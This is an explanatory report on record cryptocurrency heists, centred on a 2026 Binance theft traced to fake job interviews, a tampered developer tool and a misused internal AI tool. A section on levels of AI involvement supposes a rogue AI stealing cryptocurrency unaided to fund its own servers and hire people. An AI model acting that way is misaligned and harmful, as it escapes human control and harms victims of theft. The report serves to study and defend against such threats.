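# What record cryptocurrency heists required, and which steps AI agents could carry out

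## What is a record cryptocurrency heist, and what has to go wrong for one to succeed?

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in sync without a bank in charge. A heist is a large theft of cryptocurrency, usually from an exchange, a company that holds customers' coins and lets them trade. The largest so far was on 29 October 2026, when thieves emptied wallets at Binance, the world's biggest exchange. Binance put the loss at $6.34 billion in its incident report, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The previous record was the roughly $1.5 billion that thieves took from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in February 2025.

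In both thefts, the thieves obtained approval for transfers the owners did not want, without breaking the mathematics that protects the coins. We therefore start with who or what approves transfers.

### How people and companies hold cryptocurrency

A private key is the secret number that authorises transfers from a cryptocurrency address, so whoever has the key controls the coins. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest blockchains, the key is a random whole number k between 1 and roughly 2^256. Wallet software uses it to compute a public key, K = k × G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and the multiplication means adding G to itself k times under the curve's rules. Computing K from k takes a fraction of a second, but no practical way to compute k from K is publicly known. To send coins, the wallet combines k with the transaction details to produce a signature. Any computer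 on the network can then use K to confirm that the signature was made with k, without having access to k.

The network also confirms that the address holds enough money, but it checks little else. It does not check whether the rightful owner wanted the payment, so a thief who copies the key, or gets the owner's equipment to sign the wrong thing, produces a valid transaction. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted hours after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attacker had reached an internal system and submitted withdrawals from there. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), an outside account by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, likewise describes valid signed authorisations on Ethereum and what looked like ordinary signed transfers elsewhere.

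A wallet is the set of keys plus the software or device that uses them. The coins themselves never leave the ledger. A hot wallet is connected to the internet so that it can pay out quickly, and a cold wallet stays offline. Exchanges need both, because customers expect withdrawals within minutes but most deposits sit untouched. An intruder on the company's network can't directly reach a key that is kept offline. But the company sometimes has to move coins out of cold storage, and somebody then approves the transfer based on what a screen shows. Bybit lost its money from a cold wallet, and OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that reviews blockchain code for flaws, lists it as a cold wallet theft.

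Large holders rarely rely on a single key. A multisignature wallet releases funds only when a set number of separate key holders, called signers, approve the transfer, such as three out of five. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of compromising any one signer, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of compromising at least three of the five is then about 0.1%, or one in 860. That figure depends on the attempts being independent. If all five signers approve transfers through the same website, and the thief can alter what it displays, one compromise may be enough. Blind signing, which means approving a transaction whose real effect the signing device does not show in readable form, makes this much easier because the signer has only the website to go on.

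Multiparty computation also spreads the risk. Several machines each hold a share of the key and jointly compute a signature without any of them assembling the whole key, so a thief gains nothing by stealing one share. But the rules for when the machines should sign are in the company's own software, whereas the blockchain itself enforces the number of approvals for a multisignature wallet. A thief who can submit a request that the software accepts doesn't need the shares.

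A signing service is a company's internal system that authorises transfers automatically. An exchange of Binance's size can't have a person look at every withdrawal, so software checks each request against the company's rules and has it signed. An attacker can steal funds without obtaining a key, because the service will use the key for anyone whose requests pass. Binance's defences failed at this service. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, traces the final step to stolen credentials and a malicious script run against the wallet-signing service. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, by TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, also points to the signing infrastructure for the hot wallets.

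Some cryptocurrency is controlled by a smart contract instead of a company. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules, and it pays out to anyone who meets its conditions. If the code contains a mistake, a thief may be able to meet those conditions in a way the programmers never intended. OpenZeppelin's list for 2025 has several thefts of this kind as well as the Bybit heist, including one that exploited a rounding error at the trading service Balancer.

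### Why an approved transfer is hard to reverse

Banks can often recall a fraudulent payment because they control the accounts at both ends. Nobody plays that role for bitcoin or for ether, Ethereum's currency. Once the network has added a transfer to the ledger, only whoever holds the receiving address's key can send the coins back.

Some stolen cryptocurrency can still be frozen or seized. Stablecoins are tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the issuer can freeze them at a given address. A few networks also have a committee with emergency powers. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* credits stablecoin issuers and one such committee, the Arbitrum Security Council, with freezing nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. The attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. Exchanges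 can seize stolen coins that arrive on their own platforms, but Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that several other coin-swapping services argued after the theft that they are decentralised and can't stop anyone from using them.

The thief has to swap the stolen funds for an asset that can't be frozen before someone freezes them. According to Chainalysis, money began leaving Binance at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time and the freezes started by 5:14. In between, the thief swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, accepting a loss of about 12% to hold something that nobody could freeze.

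### What failed in the largest thefts

| Target | Date | Amount | Point of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binance (exchange) | October 2026 | $6.34bn | Signing service for hot wallets |
| Bybit (exchange) | February 2025 | about $1.5bn | Signers' approval of a transfer from a cold wallet |
| Ronin (link between two blockchains) | March 2022 | about $620m | Private keys: the thieves obtained five of nine, enough to approve |
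| Bitget (exchange) | Autumn 2026 | $388m | Company infrastructure, in TRM Labs' classification |
| Liquid Network (payment network built on Bitcoin) | September 2026 | $320m | Flaw in the software that checks transactions |
| DMM Bitcoin (exchange) | May 2024 | about $300m | A genuine transfer request, which the thieves altered |

Estimates for Binance range from $6.3 billion, the company's first figure, to $6.4 billion from Chainalysis, with TRM Labs at $6.36 billion. These differences don't affect the analysis here.

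The Liquid heist was unlike the others. Liquid's users deposit bitcoin and receive tokens called L-BTC, each of which is supposed to be backed by a real bitcoin. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) explains that a bug let the attackers create L-BTC without depositing anything and then redeem it for roughly 4,000 of the network's 4,200 bitcoin. They did not have to deceive an employee, break into an office network or obtain a signer's approval. The attackers called themselves "whitehats", the usual term for hackers who look for flaws to get them fixed, and returned 85% of the money within days but kept about $47 million.

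The other five thefts went through companies and their staff, and they account for most of the money. TRM Labs attributes 100 incidents since 2017 to North Korea, worth $12.8 billion in total. These five make up $9.1 billion of that, or 71%, while the other 95 averaged about $39 million each. Finding a bug can be enough to steal hundreds of millions of dollars, but both thefts above a billion dollars required control over a large company's approvals.

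For a record heist to succeed, several things have to go wrong together. A very large sum has to sit behind one approval process. An intruder has to gain control of that process, or of what its human approvers see. Then the money has to get out before anyone can stop it, and at Binance most of it left in about 20 minutes. I wouldn't blame any single lapse, but a cap on hourly withdrawals is the obvious missing safeguard, provided it ran on systems the intruder did not also control.

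### TraderTraitor and North Korea's share

The FBI blames both record thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) uses the name for both specific North Korean hacking activity and the people behind it. The bureau had been tracking the group since 2022 for attacks on blockchain companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. The FBI also blames the group for stealing nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency business, in April 2026, according to Greig.

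The group's place in the North Korean state is less clear. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) links it to the Lazarus Group, a collective of government hackers. *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, by the security researcher samczsun, lists TraderTraitor alongside Lazarus, and places both under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. Constantin reported that North Korea denies the Binance theft. Chainalysis made its own attribution by tracing the coins, and found that money from the Binance and Bitget thefts had been mixed, according to the South Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*.

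TRM Labs attributes 85% of the money that hackers stole in 2026 to North Korea, up from 7% in 2020. 이 reports that Chainalysis puts the share at 89%, up from 15% in 2021. One theft, from Binance, dominates the 2026 figures. TRM's figures imply that hackers stole about $8.7 billion worldwide that year, $7.4 billion of which went to North Korea. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's share drops to around 44%, which is still very large for one country.

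### The six stages of a heist

The big company thefts follow a similar course, which breaks down into six stages:

1. Choosing a target and winning trust. The attackers work out which employees have useful access, and approach them under a false identity, for example as a recruiter.
2. First access. Someone at the target, or at one of its suppliers, runs a program that gives the attackers a foothold on a computer. A supply-chain attack gets there by tampering with software or a service that the target relies on.
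3. Movement through the network. The first computer seldom has any power over money, so the attackers collect passwords and other credentials until they reach one that does.
4. Control of approval. The attackers obtain keys, take over a signing service, or get signers to approve something other than what they think they are approving.
5. Dispersal of funds. The money leaves the victim's wallets and spreads across many addresses, ahead of any freeze.
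6. Conversion into usable money. Somebody turns the coins into currency that can pay for things, usually with the help of people who will not ask where they came from.

A code flaw can let attackers skip earlier stages. The Liquid attackers went almost straight to the fourth stage after some technical study of the target.

The early stages of a heist take most of the time. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the theft, was about five months at Binance, counting from the first infected computer in June. Outside observers can miss nearly all of this period. Two days after the theft, Sabin reported that TRM Labs had found the hackers began preparing only 36 hours beforehand. TRM Labs was probably describing the preparations visible on the blockchain, since Binance had not yet published its account of the earlier months.

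### Three levels of AI involvement

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. "Hackers used AI" can mean almost anything from translating an email to having an agent run an operation, so it helps to separate three levels of AI use.

At the lowest level, AI assists a person, who carries out the stage and uses a model for part of the work, such as drafting messages or explaining unfamiliar code. At the next level, an agent carries out long stretches of the work under the direction of a person, who picks the target, supplies accounts or access, makes the important decisions, or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At the highest level, the AI is unaided, and no person chooses targets, makes decisions, supplies access or stands in for it. A human bottleneck is a step that, on current evidence, still needs a person on the attacker's side. A heist with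 even one such step does not count as unaided, even if an agent can do everything else.

Ordinary automation doesn't fit any of these levels. After the Binance theft, the stolen funds moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, across about 12,000 wallets, which was too fast for a person to approve each transfer. Greig reported that Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought this was probably a program under human oversight, not an AI agent. A script written in advance can move money very fast, but it can't hold a conversation with a suspicious engineer or work out what to do when the network differs from what the plan assumed.

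The unaided level matters most because of the risk from a rogue AI, an AI system that acts for its own ends outside anyone's control. Such a system would need money for the computing power it runs on. Cryptocurrency suits it unusually well, because holding coins requires no passport or bank account, only a private key, which software can store as easily as a person can. An AI that could carry out even a mid-sized theft alone, and spend the proceeds, could pay for its own servers and hire people for whatever it could not do itself. If it needed human accomplices from the start, they could refuse, cheat it or report it, and investigators would have someone to arrest.

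## How was $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October 2026?

The thieves spent about five months working through the computers of three Binance engineers, then took the money in under four hours. Almost everything publicly known about those five months comes from the initial incident report that Binance posted on X on 3 November 2026. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance is still investigating and that its account has not yet been independently reviewed. The evidence for the last few hours is more reliable, because the blockchains record the time of every transfer and outside analysts have examined those records.

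*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance calls the engineers A, B and C. Engineer A was a wallet DevOps engineer, someone who runs the systems behind the wallets and installs new software on them. Engineer C wrote wallet software. Engineer B was also a software engineer, but no published account describes B as having any power over wallets.

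### June: a tampered developer tool

In June, Engineer A clicked on a search advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular program that developers use to install other software on Apple computers. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, instead says the engineer downloaded the malicious software to install an AI coding tool. Both accounts can be true, since the engineer could have wanted Homebrew to install that tool. The advert made the malicious version appear above the real one in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

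Binance treats this as the start of the campaign, but the attackers may have reached the computer by chance, since other people searching for the tool could presumably have clicked the same advert. The published accounts do not establish whether the attackers were already targeting Binance or only learned afterwards whose computer they had reached.

Binance's security team caught the infection, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. That shut the attackers out, but they had already learned what A did at Binance and who else worked on the wallets. In October they came back and targeted A, whose computer held a credential that let them install software on Binance's servers. Binance had about four months in which it could have treated the wallet team as likely targets and moved their most powerful credentials off their laptops. It hasn't said whether it realised how much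 the attackers had learned in June or only after the theft.

### September: a job interview

Engineer B was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director saw from B's profile that B worked at Binance and made contact through a genuine recruitment platform. The first interview was with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. The company did not exist, but B also had a video call with its supposed chief executive, as Constantin reported. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told B to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. When B set it up, hidden malicious code ran and gave the attackers a foothold inside Binance.

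Binance calls the program "zero-day malware", which seems to mean only that it was new and that the security software on B's computer failed to recognise it. A zero-day is normally a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and such flaws are scarce and expensive. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers needed one to get in, because B ran the program for them.

Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned about phony job interviews for years, and Binance had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. But phony interviews are hard to defend against, because someone quietly looking for another job has a good reason not to tell colleagues about an interview.

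Tyler Reguly of Fortra, another security firm, told Muncaster that companies should expect employees to interview on company time and should restrict what work laptops can download and run. But Reguly conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest machines to lock down without disrupting their work. Developers routinely download and run unfamiliar code, so a rule strict enough to block the fake assignment would probably block a lot of real work too.

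### 20 October: the internal AI tool

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineers A and C. Both engineers worked on wallets, which B had no known power over. The use of the AI tool is the least explained step in the theft. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts don't explain what the tool was for, what it had permission to do or how the attackers used it.

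This could have worked in at least two ways. The tool may have had permission to act on employees' computers, for example by running programs for them. Someone using B's account could then have used the tool to do things on A's and C's machines that B could not do directly. Alternatively, the attackers may have altered the tool so that it passed malicious code to colleagues who used it. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation or both.

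The tool's intelligence would not have mattered much in either case. An ordinary program for distributing software could have served the attackers just as well if it had the same access to employees' computers. The theft is better evidence that Binance gave an internal tool too much access than that AI made the theft possible. Makhana Mornings makes the related point that Binance's findings do not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The misuse of Binance's tool also does not show whether the attackers had AI of their own.

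Two weeks before the theft, CERT-In, India's national cyber-security agency, had published guidance recommending that organisations give each AI agent its own identity and limited privileges, control which network destinations it can reach, and log its consequential actions. If Binance's tool was such an agent, those limits might have stopped a request from B's account from reaching a wallet engineer's computer. Even if they hadn't, the security team would have had nine days to notice something odd in the logs.

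### 29 October: four minutes, then four hours

Engineer A's computer held a deployment token, a credential for adding containers (self-contained software packages that run on a server) to the company's systems. Between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC on 29 October, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy their own container, and ran a malicious script against the signing service.

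The first transfers followed nine minutes later. Binance's report gives the times for XRP, a currency with its own blockchain, and for the last transfer of the night. Two accounts published the next day describe what happened on Ethereum: Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* and an analysis by Blockaid, a blockchain security firm, which FintecDaily published in Chinese translation as *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026).

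| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17:15–19:56 | Attackers work from Engineer C's computer with Engineer A's credentials | Muncaster |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the attackers | Muncaster |
| 20:20 | Signed authorisations put one of the main Ethereum hot wallets under the control of the attackers' code | Onchain Diary |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.5 billion from that wallet | FintecDaily |
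| By 20:36 | Ten more hot wallets, on four blockchains, have sent money to the attackers | FintecDaily |
| By 21:14 | Freezes have begun | Chainalysis |
| 23:56 | Last unauthorised transfer | The Straits Times |

A single transaction at 20:24 took about 39% of the total. It moved about 167,000 ether, $1.6 billion of the stablecoin USDT and dozens of smaller tokens. The attackers took most of the $6.34 billion in about 20 minutes and kept taking money for about three more hours. They used the hijacked Ethereum wallet to drain a custody account that Binance held in a smart contract. Binance also lost about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, the currencies of the Solana and Optimism networks.

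The XRP was gone by 20:09, and the $2.5 billion withdrawal came 15 minutes later, so an automatic halt triggered by the XRP transfers would have had time to act. Whether it would have stopped the withdrawal depends partly on when the attackers obtained the Ethereum signatures. A blockchain records when somebody submits a signed authorisation, which can be well after the signing. The attackers may have collected the signatures before 19:56, while they were still on Engineer C's computer. If so, switching off the signing service at 20:10 would have been too late for the Ethereum wallet, and Binance would have had to cancel the authorisations or move the money before the attackers used the signatures.

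Blockaid says its system raised an alert less than two minutes after the large withdrawal. Binance also received an internal alert about large transfers, but the published accounts don't include its time.

### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the transfers

When Binance noticed the theft, it suspended withdrawals. This didn't end the theft, because a suspension only blocks requests from customers, and the attackers, who weren't customers, could make transfers without going through the same queue.

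On Ethereum, the attackers also gave their own code control of Binance's wallet. Since 2025, an ordinary Ethereum account has been able to sign an authorisation that hands control to a smart contract, a feature meant to make wallets more convenient. The network keeps this arrangement in place until the account signs a new authorisation to replace or cancel it. The attackers therefore no longer needed the signing service for each transfer from the wallet, and shutting the service down would not by itself have stopped those transfers.

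To end this, Binance had to cancel the authorisations themselves. The Straits Times reports that the company had to build new procedures for doing so during the attack, which slowed its response. Binance ran wallets holding billions of dollars on a network with this feature and had no rehearsed way to switch it off. The Straits Times also mentions 50 "signing transactions", whereas Onchain Diary found one transaction carrying 50 signed authorisations. These are presumably the same 50.

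The hijacked wallet can't explain every transfer. The feature exists on Ethereum and some networks built to work like it, but not on Bitcoin or the XRP blockchain. On those two, the attackers needed a valid signature for each payment. Binance hasn't said which coins were still leaving just before midnight. If they included bitcoin, the attackers either still had access to the signing service hours after the alarm or were using signatures they had obtained earlier.

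### Which controls failed

The theft followed the six stages in order, except that the attackers had to gain first access twice. Binance has not published which safeguards it had, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from how the attack went and what the company repaired.

| Stage | What happened | Control that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target and winning trust | The June infection exposes the wallet team's roles; fake recruiters approach Engineer B in September | Follow-up after June, which dealt with the computer and credentials but not with what the attackers had learned |
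| First access | Engineer A installs a tampered tool; Engineer B later runs a fake assignment | Limits on what work computers can download and run; security software, which caught the first infection but missed the second |
| Movement through the network | The attackers go from B's computer to A's and C's by way of the AI tool | Limits on what the tool could reach, and for whom |
| Control of approval | A's stolen credentials and a new container give access to the signing service | Protection of a powerful credential; checks on new software before it could reach the signing service |
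| Dispersal of funds | Money leaves from 20:05 to 23:56 | An automatic cap or halt; a ready procedure for cancelling authorisations |
| Conversion into usable money | The thieves swap some stablecoins for ether | Mostly outside Binance's control, since it depended on how fast token issuers acted |

Binance's repairs support most of this account. By 3 November it had rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, replaced the affected devices, revoked engineers' credentials and tokens, and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. It had also stepped up security scans on employees' devices and improved the software that detects unusual behaviour.

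The fourth stage looks like the worst failure. With billions of dollars behind the signing service, a second person should have had to approve the container from a different computer, although a company of 10 people might reasonably let one engineer's credential put new software into a live system. Whether Binance had no such rule or the token allowed the attackers to get around it is unclear from the published accounts. A second approval could still have failed, since the attackers controlled two wallet engineers' computers, but it would have forced them to compromise or deceive another approver.

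### What changed between Binance's two accounts

Binance gave a brief first explanation early on 30 October. It said the theft might have involved a DevOps engineer's compromised laptop, through which an attacker reached a "service container". Four days later, the account included three engineers, a fake employer and an AI tool.

The first statement was roughly right about the last step. Engineer A was the DevOps engineer, and A's credentials gave the attackers a route to the signing service. But the attackers launched the theft from Engineer C's computer and deployed their own container, while the statement could be read to mean that they had broken into an existing one. It also implied that compromising one laptop was enough. Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, later said that the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach".

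The reported loss rose slightly, from about $6.3 billion to $6.34 billion. The reported frozen sum fell from about $3 billion to $2.85 billion, which still depends on reconciliation and market prices. In its first statement, Binance promised to cover all losses from its own money and an emergency fund called SAFU. By 3 November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, according to Gulf News' *How fake job interviews helped hackers steal $6.34 billion from Binance*, and the rest were thinly traded currencies that are harder to buy.

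Binance and outside analysts still disagree about whether a private key leaked. Binance found no evidence that one did, but Blockaid concluded that the attackers had a copy of the key to the main Ethereum wallet. Blockaid says its automated system confirmed this within 11 minutes. However, blockchain data can't confirm it, because a stolen key and a misused signing service produce equally valid signatures. Onchain Diary looked at the same evidence and left open who had been able to sign.

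The number of blockchains involved favours Binance's version. Money left wallets on Ethereum, Bitcoin, Tron, Solana, the XRP blockchain and others, which would normally have needed several different keys. Access to one service that could sign for all of them is a simpler explanation than the theft of each key, although an intruder deep enough in the wallet system might have copied many keys at once. Only Binance has the internal logs, and it has an interest in the answer, so this is a good question for the independent review.

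It would help if the reviewers also established what the AI tool did, why the attackers needed Engineer C's computer as well as Engineer A's credentials, and what they were doing in the nine days after they gained control of both machines. They may have been studying the signing service, preparing the Ethereum code, or waiting for a convenient evening. The theft would have been much harder if it required nine days of difficult technical work than if the attackers spent that time waiting.

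### Attribution and denial

The day after the theft, Poireault (2026) reported in *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* that leading cryptocurrency analysts had attributed it to an elite North Korean hacking unit. The FBI and Binance also attributed the hack to North Korea, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). Gulf News reported that Kim Jong Un's sister, a powerful figure in the North Korean government, called the FBI's claim "absurd rhetoric".

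The attribution to North Korea is probably correct. The analysts named North Korea on 30 October, before Binance disclosed the fake interview, so they were presumably relying on the movement of the coins. The interview matched a technique North Korean groups have used for years, but this adds only a little support because the technique is so well known that others could copy it.

Chainalysis found that money from the Binance and Bitget thefts had been mixed, which is harder to fake. The mixing suggests that the same people, or people who work together, controlled the money from both thefts. But it links the Binance theft to North Korea only as strongly as other evidence links the Bitget theft to North Korea.

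### Was the theft avoidable?

*The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided* (Shah, 2026) is a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Shah asks what it will take for policymakers to wake up to such threats. Binance's own account gives considerable support to Shah's view that the heist was avoidable. The company had a warning in June involving the same engineer whose credentials the attackers used in October. The attackers got in through a familiar trick, and each later step depended on access that Binance could have narrowed beforehand.

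However, a company that faces dozens of attempts a year can't treat every one as the start of a record theft, and it is clear only in hindsight that the June infection was the one that mattered. The company also can't guarantee that no engineer will ever run a malicious program.

That argument is much stronger for the early stages than for the late ones. Binance could not count on stopping every fake recruiter, but it could decide how much money sat in hot wallets, how much could leave in an hour, and how many people had to approve new software near the signing service. Strict limits might still have allowed a large theft, but to take $6.34 billion the attackers had to keep moving money for nearly four hours after the first transfer.

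## How does a fake job offer lead to a compromised computer, and how much work does it take?

North Korean hackers had been using fake job offers for at least four years before they approached Binance's Engineer B in September 2026. The attackers pose as an employer and, during what looks like a normal hiring process, get an engineer to open a file or run a program that infects the computer. The thefts from Ronin in 2022 and DMM Bitcoin in 2024 both started this way. In Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, calls such interviews a common technique among suspected North Korean crypto hackers.

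### Why engineers fall for it

Recruiters contact software engineers all the time, so a stranger's message about a job isn't suspicious. Employers often set coding tests, which give candidates a good reason to run a stranger's program. Candidates also rarely tell their current employer about the offer, so the company's security team doesn't get to check it.

An interviewer can also ask questions that would sound odd from anyone else, such as which systems a candidate works on. The attackers use the answer to judge whether that person's computer is worth infecting. They send the malicious file late in the process, so candidates who become suspicious early drop out before seeing it. If those candidates report the approach, their security team has no program to examine.

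Attackers also use pretexts other than a job offer. *北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について（注意喚起）* (2024), an alert from Japan's National Police Agency, cyber-security centre (NISC) and financial regulator (FSA), describes attackers who use other people's names and photographs, pose as company executives and tailor their first message to the skills on the target's profile. Some ask for help with a faulty program. This also gives an engineer a reason to run unfamiliar code, but a job offer is a better excuse for weeks of conversation.

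### What happens when the engineer runs the program

A program normally has the same permissions as the person who starts it. So if an engineer runs a coding test that contains hidden malware, the malware can read most of what the engineer can read, including saved passwords, and can keep the attackers connected after the test ends.

It can also copy session cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser to keep the user logged in. Someone with a copy can often pass as the employee without knowing the password. According to the Japanese alert, attackers may then quickly work out how the company's systems fit together and where that employee's permissions would let them take money.

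A junior engineer with access to wallets can be a better target than a senior one without it. At Binance, the attackers still had to reach two colleagues' computers after infecting Engineer B's. At DMM Bitcoin's supplier, the first person they deceived already had access to the system that managed customers' wallets.

### Ronin, 2022

Ronin is a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis runs for its game Axie Infinity. In early 2022, people claiming to represent a company that did not exist encouraged Sky Mavis staff to apply for jobs there, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* (2022). One source said the approaches came through LinkedIn. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received an offer with extremely generous pay. The offer was a PDF, and when the engineer downloaded it, spyware got into Ronin's systems.

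This account comes from two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the theft, and Sky Mavis declined to comment. The company's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, confirms that the attackers compromised one employee and used that access to get into its systems. It mentions constant attacks on staff through social channels but no job offer. The two accounts are consistent, but the evidence for the interviews and the PDF comes from The Block's sources.

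Transfers out of Ronin needed approval from five of nine validators, computers that each held a private key. Sky Mavis controlled four of them, so the attackers needed one more. They got the fifth approval by using an old permission from the Axie DAO, a group that supports the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had asked the group for help with heavy traffic, and the group had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. The attackers therefore only had to compromise Sky Mavis's systems, although the five-approval rule should have forced them to compromise at least two organisations.

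On 23 March the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in two transactions. Sky Mavis did not notice until 29 March, because it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The Block values the theft at $540 million, below the usual estimate of $620 million. The two totals work out to about $2,960 and $3,420 per ether, so the difference probably reflects a rise in ether's price between the theft and its discovery.

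### DMM Bitcoin, 2024

The attackers reached DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, by deceiving an employee of Ginco rather than any of the exchange's own staff. Ginco, a wallet software company, handled the exchange's deposits and withdrawals under contract, according to Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは?* (2024). In March 2024, someone posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted the employee and sent a link to a malicious program, presented as a pre-employment test.

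The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024) describes what happened next, based on a joint statement by the FBI, the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre and Japan's National Police Agency. The employee copied the program to a personal page on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and the attackers then compromised the employee. Copying code doesn't normally infect a computer, so the employee presumably ran it too. In mid-May the attackers used stolen session cookies to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. In late May they probably used this access to alter a genuine transfer request from a DMM employee. The exchange lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million at the time, or about 48.2 billion yen according to the FSA's *Alert*.

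DMM kept its customers' coins in cold wallets, so Trend Micro infers that the request was to move coins from a cold wallet to a hot one. If so, cold storage did little to protect them, because the exchange was already taking coins out and the attackers only had to change the request. It is less clear how the altered request got past DMM's own checks.

DMM detected the loss at 13:26 on 31 May, according to AFP's *Japan crypto exchange says lost $300 mn bitcoin in 'leak'*. In September, Japan's financial regulator ordered it to identify the cause, improve its risk management and clarify who was responsible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss*. DMM took out large loans after the theft, then agreed in November to transfer all its accounts to another company and close, according to The Record.

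Other exchanges waited almost seven months for official confirmation that the attack had started with a message to another company's employee. JVCEA's *流出事故の発生を受けた再発防止の取り組みについて* (2025) says that JVCEA, the Japanese exchanges' self-regulatory body, asked every member holding customers' coins to check its systems immediately after the theft, and ran a more formal round of checks in September. Both came before the authorities published the cause on 24 December, after which JVCEA ran another round to address it.

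### Why attackers have so many people to choose from

A company can train its own engineers but has much less control over its suppliers'. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査概要* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, describes how attackers can get into an exchange. They start by deceiving or compromising a person, who may be one of the exchange's own developers or operators, someone at a vendor or outside contractor, a developer of its wallet system, or a maintainer of the free, publicly available code in its software.

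In March 2026, attackers broke into the cloud systems of Resolv, which issues a token meant to hold a steady value. They deceived an outside developer who worked with Resolv and used stolen credentials to get in. They then took control of the signing permission for issuing tokens and created a large quantity with nothing to back them.

Attackers can also approach several people at the same company. The joint statement on DMM describes this as typical of TraderTraitor, and The Block reports several approaches at Sky Mavis. If each of ten engineers has a 5% chance of falling for a fake job offer, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A single infected computer is enough for a foothold, so each extra engineer makes a company easier to enter, unlike extra signers, who make a multisignature wallet harder to rob.

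Attackers can contact ten colleagues at once with less risk that the colleagues will compare notes than in most other scams, because people tend to keep job searches secret.

### How often attempts succeed

Binance reported blocking 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 up to early November, or about one every five days. At least one more attempt, the interview with Engineer B, got through. Taken at face value, that is a success rate of one in 58, or 1.7%.

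That figure is rough. Engineers probably ignored many messages without reporting them, which would make the success rate per approach lower. The 57 may also include other kinds of threat, such as North Koreans applying for jobs at Binance. Even a low success rate is dangerous for a company that faces this many attempts. If each of 58 attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 44%.

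No comparable count of failed attempts exists for the whole industry, but governments have named some of the successful thefts. A joint government statement published by Japan's economy ministry, METI (2025), lists five thefts attributed to North Korea, ranging from $16 million at Rain Management to $308 million at DMM. It also warns of well-disguised approaches to people in the industry but does not establish how many of the five thefts began with a fake job offer.

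### Who has to take part

A convincing hiring process needs a recruiter to make contact, an interviewer who can discuss the work, and a company that looks real when the candidate searches for it. At Binance the attackers invented at least three employees. One person could write messages for all of them, but playing several roles is harder on video calls. The approach to the team at Drift, a trading platform that thieves robbed in 2026, lasted much longer. TRM Labs thinks North Korean hackers have become more precise, partly by meeting targets in person.

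The Security Alliance, a non-profit group of cryptocurrency security researchers, keeps a list of front companies used to make fake job offers. The list works best if attackers reuse these companies, which they have some reason to do because a plausible company history takes effort to build. But a company invented for one target may not appear on any list until after the theft.

Besides the interviewers, the team needs people to write the malicious program, search the victim's network and understand the wallets well enough to empty them. These people may never speak to the target.

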